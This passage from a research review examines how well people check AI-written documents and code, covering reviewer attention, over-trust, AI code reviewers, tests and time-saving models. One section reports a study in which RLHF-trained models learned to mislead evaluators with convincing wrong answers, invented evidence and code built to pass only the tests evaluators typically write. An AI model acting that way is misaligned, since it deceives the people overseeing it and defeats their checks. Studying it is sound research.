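Reviewers probably miss some errors because they don't read the text, and others because they read it but don't recognize the error. The physicians who signed dictated notes with blanks still in them apparently hadn't read those lines. But the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the wrong assertions, although each was only one line long, and many participants in Braz and colleagues' study missed a security flaw even after a warning.

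Eye tracking could separate the two by recording whether a reviewer looked at the faulty line. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* summarises work by Chandrika and colleagues, who found that reviewers who spent more time looking at buggy code tended to find more bugs. Someone who has spotted a bug will also keep looking at it to work out what is wrong, so the correlation doesn't show that looking longer leads people to find bugs.

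### How people read code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. They had up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run. People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects released before October 2021. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and added the prompt that had supposedly produced each one. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one, which means that differences in reading should come from the label.

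Participants looked at labelled code for longer when it took some effort to understand, but the label made little difference for very short or simple passages. It added about 5 seconds to the 15 that participants spent on six lines of fairly complex code, and about 15 seconds for a 25-line function. The study's figure of "up to 60%" longer comes from that one function.

Eye movements are short when people read line by line and long when they skim. They were no shorter in this reading, so the researchers conclude that it was no more thorough. But reading every line twice instead of once wouldn't shorten eye movements either, and most people would call that more thorough.

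Even with the label, participants looked at the code only briefly. If 15 extra seconds was a 60% increase, they looked at the 25-line function for about 25 seconds without the label and 40 with it. Those times correspond to 3,600 and 2,250 lines an hour, far faster than the 200 associated with more thorough review in Kemerer and Paulk's data. The real pace was slower, because these times leave out eye movements and writing comments. But with a ten-minute limit, nobody could review a whole file at less than about 460 lines an hour.

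The researchers planted faults in every file but did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The study therefore can't show whether the extra time helped, or whether people who missed a fault had looked at it. It is evidence against the idea that people pay less attention to code just because they think an AI wrote it.

Trust seemed to affect what participants looked for. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said the label hadn't changed their approach, and 12 said they had applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager who trusted AI more said they paid little attention to AI code unless they had spare time, yet spent longer on the labelled passages. A reviewer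 who concentrates on readability and style could spend a long time on AI code and still miss a logical error.

Other labels also change how people read without clearly changing what they decide. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six fixes to a Java program, with labels that varied each fix's priority and its author's seniority. Students rated high-priority fixes as better quality, although the researchers had controlled for quality, but were no more or less likely to accept them. The author's seniority changed where students looked but not how well they did. Students were generally unaware that the labels had influenced them, so reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check are weak evidence.

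### When a better system gets less checking

Reviewers over-trust a system when they believe it makes mistakes less often than it does, and so check its output too little. But reviewers may also check less because they correctly believe that a system is usually right.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, the first 12 for practice. They had to decide whether to interview each candidate based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from people who had taken an international skills test, so each decision had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and the instructions stated the accuracy.

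Recruiters spent about 20 seconds per application without AI, 30 with the 75% system and 19 with the 85% system. The difference between the two systems is statistically significant, although recruiters opened about the same amount of information on each candidate with both.

The evidence that the better system made recruiters less accurate is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two systems was not significant. Recruiters with the worse system scored slightly higher on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, and this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins doubts that this result would replicate but is more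 optimistic about the result for time. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described one system as performing "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have had an effect.

Collins also points out that the better system would have scored 85% on its own. Recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points, which means they overruled correct recommendations more often than wrong ones. They followed the better system too little, even though they spent less time checking it.

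In Dell'Acqua's model, better AI can lead to worse decisions even when people know exactly how accurate it is. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking always gives the right answer but subtracts 0.1 from that value. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it without checking is worth 0.85 and checking is worth 0.9, so the reviewer checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, following it is worth 0.95, so the reviewer stops checking and 5% of the decisions are wrong.

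The result depends on how well checking works. If checking caught only half the errors, it would raise accuracy with the 85% system to 92.5%. The value would be 0.825 after subtracting 0.1 for the effort of checking, which is less than the 0.85 the reviewer would get without checking. Reviewers also have less reason to check when someone else has to deal with the errors they miss.

### The effort and reward of checking

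*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied the effort and reward of checking. Online participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions. To keep differences in trust from affecting the results, they didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or describe it in human terms.

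When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking was easier. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route was highlighted, because a wrong route visibly passed through a wall. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

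In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These experiments are good evidence that people check less when checking is hard or poorly rewarded, even if nothing has encouraged them to trust the system. They are weaker evidence about documents and code, where errors are rarely as obvious as a line through a wall. The explanations in the maze experiments also always showed the AI's mistake, but AI-written explanations can be wrong, and Kaufman and Murali found that flawed ones made programmers' judgments worse.

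People who are willing to check may still not know which answers need it. In an experiment on LLM answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw answers without an uncertainty display did not check wrong ones significantly more often than right ones. Even when a display showed how uncertain the model was about its answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for only 51% of wrong answers, compared with 40% of right ones.

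The evidence that over-trust causes people to miss errors in AI-written work is mostly correlational. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the coding assistant more gave less secure answers, but they may also have known less about security. A better test would be to give people the same AI output, tell them different things about how often the system is wrong, and count the errors they miss.

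### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease in medical images.

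*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the searches contain one. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this low-prevalence effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

There are several possible explanations. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one in which people get used to answering that no target is present and start to do so too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

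The effect could plausibly apply to document review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical image screening with older attention experiments, in which people watched for a brief signal. A medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a reviewer can likewise look at a draft or a code change for as long as they choose.

But this evidence comes from visual search, not from reviewing AI-written text or code. The experiments on AI output in earlier sections didn't test for the low-prevalence effect. Kaufman and Murali kept the share of wrong assertions at half, and the patient-message simulation had errors in 4 of its 18 drafts. Dell'Acqua varied how often the AI was wrong, but told recruiters how accurate it was and didn't report what share of its mistakes they caught. If the effect does apply to reviewing AI output, people may miss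 a larger share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are often rarer than in these experiments, and that share would rise as models improve.

A higher miss rate wouldn't necessarily let more errors through. The table applies Wolfe and colleagues' figures to 1,000 drafts, assuming one error per faulty draft.

| | Half of drafts faulty | 1% of drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 500 | 10 |
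| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 35 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Drafts reviewed per error caught | About 2 | About 143 |

Fewer errors get through with the better drafts, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. But a reviewer has to read about 66 times as many drafts to catch each error, so review costs much more per error caught.

It is also unclear what should count as prevalence in a document. A long report may almost always contain a typo but very rarely a dangerous error. Repeatedly finding small problems might keep reviewers alert, or it might distract them from serious ones.

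### Errors that look right

Errors are harder for reviewers to recognise when the wrong answer is close to the right one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If better models make smaller mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, though each mistake may do less harm.

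Training may also make AI output more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, training may teach the model to write more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing each of two small models before and after RLHF.

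In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on general ratings of chatbot answers and the other on judgments of arguments like those in the task. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

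| Task and reward | Evaluators' decisions that were wrong | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The second column compares only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. Training made evaluators more likely to approve the models' answers but barely made the answers more accurate. With the task-specific ratings, evaluators did worse than a coin flip.

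Evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they tried no less hard. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for output from both before and after training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the time limit made answers in the reading task very hard to check. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so reading all of it in three minutes would have required reading over 1,200 words a minute. Evaluators had to rely partly on the model's arguments, which were more consistent after training and used invented evidence more convincingly.

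Evaluators could check more in the programming task, but the model had been trained to pass the kind of tests they were likely to write. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Some of the resulting programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed many of the full set. They were also harder to read. The result is partly due to this choice of reward, but it matters for everyday programming, where people often check an agent's code mainly by seeing whether it works.

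### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) argues that the original paper's training setup was unrealistic. Each story was cut to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which by GPT-4o's assessment left too little information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so its scores could reflect how persuasive an argument was but not whether the answer was right.

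The critics repeated the training for the general-ratings version of the reading task, using the full stories, a newer model and a prompt with instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer became less accurate as its rewards rose. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy didn't return. Missing information can therefore explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original pattern.

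Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique makes the study poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It weakens the finding about reviewers less, because the critics didn't repeat the human evaluations. Whatever made the models more persuasive, evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers despite spending at least as much time on them.

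### Which causes have support for AI output?

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that reviewers miss errors because the errors are convincing. Wen and colleagues varied how models wrote and counted the wrong answers that people accepted, but they used small, older models and short time limits. Studies of job applications and mazes provide good evidence that people check less when a system is more accurate or when checking takes more effort, but it is still uncertain how many additional errors this causes people to miss in AI-written documents or code.

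The low-prevalence effect is well established in visual search, but applying it to AI-written text or code is an extrapolation. Surveys and signed notes show that people don't always read what they approve, so reviewers probably miss some errors because they don't look at the output enough. We don't know how many, because the study that measured looking most closely, using eye tracking, did not count the defects people found.

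## Can AI reviewers, tests and smaller changes make human checking cheaper or better?

Teams that can't read everything closely use aids such as AI tools that comment on the work, tests that run the code, and rules that keep each change small. An aid can add work, because somebody has to deal with its false alarms, and it can make reviewers less likely to look for errors it missed. Few studies measure how an aid affects both review time and the number of errors found.

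### Starting from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* measures both. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review the programs. The developers wrote a third of the 72 reviews without AI help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared this complete review themselves but presented it as AI output to simulate a much better tool. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own.

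| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | None provided | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Review time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Review time, median | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Neither kind of AI help saved time. Even when all the comments were correct, developers still had to read them and check them against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but with only about 20 usable timings per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate saving or loss.

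The complete review reduced the time per issue found. The programs had an average of four planted issues, so developers spent roughly 21 minutes for each planted issue they found without AI, 28 with ChatGPT's review and 14 with the complete one. An accurate AI reviewer could therefore reduce the time it takes to find each defect without making reviews any shorter.

ChatGPT's review didn't help developers find more of the planted issues. They reported 50%, but would have reported 71% if they had kept the 42% it listed and found half of the others. ChatGPT may have found mostly issues that people notice anyway, but developers also seem to have looked mainly at the places it flagged. Across all their reviews, developers working without AI commented on 484 different lines, while those starting from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, despite reporting more issues overall. Individual reviews covered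 about as many lines in each condition, so the AI-assisted reviewers' comments overlapped more. If two colleagues start from the same AI review, the second may therefore add less than usual.

Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but the researchers didn't count how many of these were false alarms. Two outside developers rated severity on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6, compared with 1.8 for additional issues people found on their own and 2.2 for the planted ones. The final reviews were about 70% longer than those written without AI, so the code's author had more to read. Because the complete review contained no false comments, the experiment can't show whether people would catch a very good tool's occasional mistakes.

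Tufano and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished. That would keep the reviewer's search independent but take more time. A stronger AI reviewer may also help more, as CriticGPT did in McAleese and colleagues' study.

### Review time in companies

Two large companies have measured active review time in randomised trials, and neither found a reduction. In July 2023, Google gave about half of its developers AutoCommenter, an AI tool that comments on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in the total duration of reviews, the time developers spent actively reviewing, or the number of rounds between author and reviewer. Developers wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they looked things up less often.

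Meta tested a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and writes code to fix the problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that in the first of two trials in late 2024, reviewers who could see these fixes spent 6.7% longer looking at each change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers felt they had to check the AI's fix as well as the author's code. Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they clicked to see them, and there was no significant slowdown in the second trial. Authors accepted fixes for roughly 11% of the comments that called for a change, about as often as before. The new display left checking the fix to the author, who already knew the code.

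Smaller companies report larger effects in both directions. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of an AI reviewer at Tata 1mg, a healthcare company that also sells the tool. The AI commented on a third of the pull requests, and the rest were split into two control groups. Average review time for the pull requests with AI comments was 17% lower than in one control group and 29% lower than in the other.

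Those averages are hard to trust. They were 198 hours with the tool and 240 and 278 without it, while the medians were 25 minutes with the tool and 46 and 47 without, so a few changes that stayed open for weeks probably account for most of the total. The averages of the two control groups also differed by 16%, almost as much as the smaller estimate of the tool's effect. The medians are more convincing, but Khare and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to programmers getting comments immediately instead of waiting for a person, which doesn't mean that people read the code faster.

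*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average time to close a pull request at the appliance maker Beko rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI reviewer. The trend differed among the three projects studied, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change, so some of the extra time may have gone into improving the code. They also complained of faulty and irrelevant comments. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) reports merge times more than 60% lower with help from GPT, but merge time usually includes waiting and corrections as well as review.

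None of these company tests measured what share of defects reviewers caught. The extra viewing time at Meta could have led to better code, and reviewers at Tata 1mg could have missed more defects in their shorter reviews.

### AI reviewers in place of people

An AI reviewer would save the most human time if it could replace human reviewers. Researchers often test whether it could by measuring what share of human reviewers' comments the AI also makes. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT matched 10% of the 447 comments people had left on 179 pull requests. The researchers expect that using it alongside human reviewers would create more work, because people would have to check its many other comments.

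The share was even lower for agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 446 pull requests that changed such files, and gave them the whole project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. Codex raised 1.3% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

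Instruction files are particularly hard for AI reviewers to check. No compiler or test can show whether an instruction is necessary or out of date. About a third of the concerns were that something was missing, and a reviewer can suggest many additions without naming the one a maintainer wants. Other concerns depended on what maintainers thought was worth saying. People complained 146 times that an instruction was trivial, and the AI reviewers matched only one of these complaints. An agent may also load the file it is reviewing as its own instructions. Some reviews were too brief, with nearly a third of Codex's under 600 characters.

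AI reviewers do better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools found 20–32% of the problems and four tools together found 41.5%. The rate of false alarms varies widely. About three-quarters of one industrial tool's comments were valid, but in another benchmark, only about 5% of comments were valid from AI reviewers that found a large share of the problems, so a person would have to read about 20 comments to find one valid problem.

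The share of human comments that an AI matches doesn't show what share of defects it finds, because the AI gets no credit for a valid problem that no human reviewer raised. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the AI reviewers' unmatched comments were valid. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* scores AI reviewers against confirmed bugs, which gives them credit for bugs that human reviewers missed.

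Finding a problem helps only if somebody fixes it. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one AI wrote fixes for 12 software issues, an AI from another company reviewed them, and the first AI decided which comments to act on. Hidden tests gave the same result before and after the review in all 40 completed runs. The sample is small, and the review may have improved things the tests didn't cover.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

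A fairer comparison judges comments from people and AI by the same standard. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and three AI reviewers, which could also open a paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

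| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers raised more false alarms than the best referee but fewer than the worst, although the differences from the worst were not significant. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms rated as meeting all three standards. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped by letting it leave out weaker points. The top-rated referees had no limit and received about twice as many of these favourable ratings, 544 compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who received only GPT-5.2's review would have had less to read but would have missed many useful criticisms.

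About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human referee had raised, and 82% of these were correct. Some came from reading the code. For example, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in one paper with the paper's code and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said they didn't regularly inspect code because it would take too long. The AI reviewer did a check that referees often skip, so it could improve the review without saving them time.

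The study also found little agreement between human reviewers. A second human referee raised about 26% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised about 27%. Even a good reviewer may match only a small share of another's comments, so ChatGPT's 10% on pull requests is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the referees' criticisms. But AI reviewers repeated one another more than people did, so a second or third AI may add less than another person would.

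According to the scientists, the AI reviewers' most common fault was asking for something that researchers in the field don't normally provide. The scientists also said that in 37 comments, an AI reviewer claimed something was missing when it was in the paper. In one, the reviewer complained that the authors hadn't corrected a known bias in air-pollution data, although the paper included an equation for doing so. An author can answer such a complaint quickly, but an editor who doesn't know the paper may have to search for the passage. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how long this takes.

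### Tests and machine-checked proofs

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The reviewer no longer has to work out what the code does with that input, but someone still has to decide which inputs matter and what the results should be. Zietsman (2026) gives the example of a list of ten items shown five to a page. The test requests the second page and fails unless it contains items 6 to 10. It can run again after every later change with almost no human time.

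Zietsman compared tests of this kind, called executable specifications, with AI reviewers on small functions that each had one planted bug. The specifications caught every bug. The AI reviewers reliably caught familiar programming mistakes but often missed bugs that broke a rule from outside the code. One function broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and none of four AI reviewers caught it. In another, the bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five attempts.

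The comparison favours the specifications, as Zietsman acknowledges, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. If their author had also confused the two fuel reserves, the faulty function would have passed. A specification can help only with cases its author thought of and understood correctly.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment with one-line assertions suggests that people may not be good at checking specifications either. METR's maintainers found that code can pass its tests and still have serious problems. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which language models focused their tests on the kinds of mistakes they make themselves and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

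Reviewers seem to combine running code with reading it. In a survey of 239 people for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), respondents ranked eight review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Running or trying out the code ranked higher for AI-written pull requests, with an average of 4.91, than for human-written ones, with 5.98. These rankings can't show whether total review time rose or fell.

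A machine-checked proof goes further than a test because it covers every case described in a theorem. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step, so nobody has to read the proof, however long it is. The reviewer still has to read the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether they match what the task's owner wanted.

For example, suppose a theorem is that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A reviewer who overlooks this omission will accept a useless program because its proof is valid. The proof may also rely on assumptions about other software or hardware that don't hold in practice, and it covers speed or security only if the theorem includes them.

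Failed tests and proofs can be false alarms. A test fails on correct code if the test's expected result is wrong, and an attempt to prove a true theorem may fail because nobody has found the right argument. Proofs save the most reading when the theorem is much shorter than the work it covers. They are little help in checking a clinical note, because no theorem can establish what a patient said.

### Smaller changes, checklists and linked sources

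Reviewers do worse on larger changes, but in the experiment on change decomposition, dividing changes reduced false alarms but not missed defects. Reviewers also have to get to know the code again for each smaller change. If that takes ten minutes and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one 400-line change would take 130 minutes, while four 100-line changes would take 160. The extra half hour is worthwhile only if shorter reviews catch more defects or make repairs easier. Smaller changes may not get approved sooner either. At Tata 1mg, the number of lines changed had almost no correlation with review time (0.004 to 0.095 in the three groups), perhaps because most of that time was spent waiting.

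Showing reviewers what else a change affects may help more. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 people reviewed code with and without a tool that traced a change's effects on the rest of the program. With the tool, they reviewed quickly and found more bugs. The experiment is too small for a reliable estimate, but it suggests a tool can improve speed and detection when it supplies information reviewers would otherwise have to work out themselves.

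Checklists may help reviewers notice problems they can recognise but aren't looking for, as a warning did in Braz and colleagues' experiment. A checklist would probably help less, because the warning told participants that there was a flaw to find. Fagan's inspectors used lists of common errors as one part of a longer process, so their results don't show how much the lists contributed.

Links to sources save reviewers the time spent finding the relevant passage, but reviewers still have to read it, since a real source may not support the claim. Being able to check against a recording may have helped the transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes, but their training may have helped too. Rahman and colleagues call for studies of whether people review AI-written changes better when they have records of where the code came from and how its author tested it.

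Links also help reviewers catch false statements more than omissions. If each sentence of a visit note linked to the recording, a doctor could quickly check what the note says, but an allergy left out of the note would have no link.

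## When does checking cost less than doing the work oneself?

AI saves time overall when writing the request, waiting for the output, reviewing it, repairing it and later dealing with the defects that review missed take less time than doing the job by hand and dealing with the errors a person would have made. Each study in the earlier sections measures only some of these times. A calculation can still show which of them matter most and how large each would have to be to change whether AI saves time. Lijo gives the most complete calculation, and other models of delegation change some of its assumptions.

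### A ceiling on the speedup

Suppose a job takes H minutes by hand. With AI, the worker spends P minutes writing the request, L minutes waiting and V minutes reviewing the draft. Even if the draft is perfect, the job takes P + L + V minutes, so AI can speed it up by a factor of at most H / (P + L + V).

Even if writing the request took no time and the model answered instantly, GDPval's average times for working by hand and for review would limit the speedup to 404/109, or about 3.7. A more accurate model can't raise that limit if someone still spends that long reviewing every output. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that figure leaves out review.

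The estimated speedup of 2.32 for GPT-5.5 is almost two-thirds of the ceiling. Halving the review time would raise the speedup to 3.37, and eliminating every failed draft would raise it to 3.56. With GPT-5, halving the review time would have raised the speedup only from 1.12 to 1.32, because failed drafts took up most of the time.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the review time used to calculate it. A task's owner who needed 60 minutes to review the work, instead of the graders' 109, would have a ceiling of 6.7. If reviewing AI-written code changes took the same 5% to 33% of production time as reviewing ordinary changes at Google, the ceiling for code would be between 3 and 20. That range excludes any time the programmer who requested the code spends checking it.

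If review time grows in proportion to the work, the maximum share of time saved is the same for large tasks as for small ones. Liang (*The Novelty Bottleneck*, 2026) argues that review time does grow this way. In the model, better AI reduces the human effort per unit of work, but a task twice as long still needs about twice the effort unless software can do the checking. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumption that people must inspect a fixed share of the output. The model is more informative about errors that build up over a long task. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, 37% of its runs will be error-free.

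Checking an agent's work partway through may take less time than reviewing everything at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Should Users Check?* with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. The researchers chose checkpoints using a model that weighed the time each check takes against the risk of having to redo later steps. Participants finished 13.5% sooner with these checkpoints than when they checked only at the end.

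People could also exceed the ceiling by leaving some outputs unreviewed. If GDPval's experts could safely skip reviewing half of the drafts, the ceiling would double to about 7.4. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much review people could skip in six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund. When the AI tool gave only answers, nothing indicated which ones to skip, so Ahuja assumes people would review all of them. When the tool also cited sources and stated its confidence, reviewing the least confident 49% of answers was usually enough to keep the final error rate at or below 1%.

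That limit held in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the other three, too many errors would have got through. The tool's stated confidence was also a weak guide to whether it was right, averaging 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ahuja didn't test human reviewers and assumed that they correct every error in the items they check.

### The break-even price of an escaped defect

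The ceiling leaves out the defects that reviewers miss. To include them, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra missed defects per task. The result is the break-even point, the minutes of later work per missed defect that would cancel out the time saved.

For example, suppose that AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, workers save 1,800 minutes, so the break-even point is 600 minutes per extra defect. AI saves time overall if each one takes less than ten hours to deal with.

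The same calculation applies to the careful and quick reviewers in the first section's example. The quick one finished 115 minutes sooner but left six more defects, so the break-even time was about 19 minutes per defect. When AI makes the work slower but better, the comparison reverses, and AI is worth using only if avoiding a defect is worth more than the break-even time. If AI makes the work both faster and better, this calculation is unnecessary.

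Health economists compare treatments using a similar ratio, with money in place of minutes and health in place of defects. The ratio is useful here because people who disagree about how much a defect matters can still use the same result. A wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do very different amounts of harm, and each reader can compare the relevant harm with the break-even figure.

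The number of extra defects is usually the hardest part to measure. If the first example truly had one extra defect per hundred tasks instead of three, the break-even point would be 1,800 minutes per extra defect, and if it had six, 300 minutes. A trial would need roughly 600 audited tasks in each group to reliably detect a rise in defective work from 2% to 5%, but METR's trial had 246 tasks in total. An audit that missed half of the defects in both groups would also double the break-even point, making AI look safer than it is.

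*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives figures for one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Over 38 cases, the clinician took 32% less time with AI but matched the experts' findings on 15 cases instead of 17. By these figures, AI saves time overall only if each wrong reading adds less time than about six unaided readings take. But a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

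Huang and colleagues also infer that this clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a single case, because the clinician got only one more reading right than the AI alone, which got 14. One more correct reading would have doubled the estimate, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

### How long to check a draft

So far, review time has been a fixed number, but reviewers can choose how long to check. Lijo models the choice as a search, using these quantities:

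- **q** is the share of drafts that contain a defect.
- **k** is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- **V** is the number of minutes spent checking.
- **R** is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect found in review.
- **c** is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs later.

The model assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the defect is equally likely to find it in each further minute. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then 1 − exp(−V/k). If k is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of defects within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer defects with each additional minute because fewer are left.

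Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute of later work on average. At the start, the chance of finding a defect in the next minute is about q/k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, so the error rate q must exceed k/(c − R). If k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, this threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

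Above the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an undiscovered defect in the draft falls to 0.85%. This takes k × ln(q/0.0085) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects found | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
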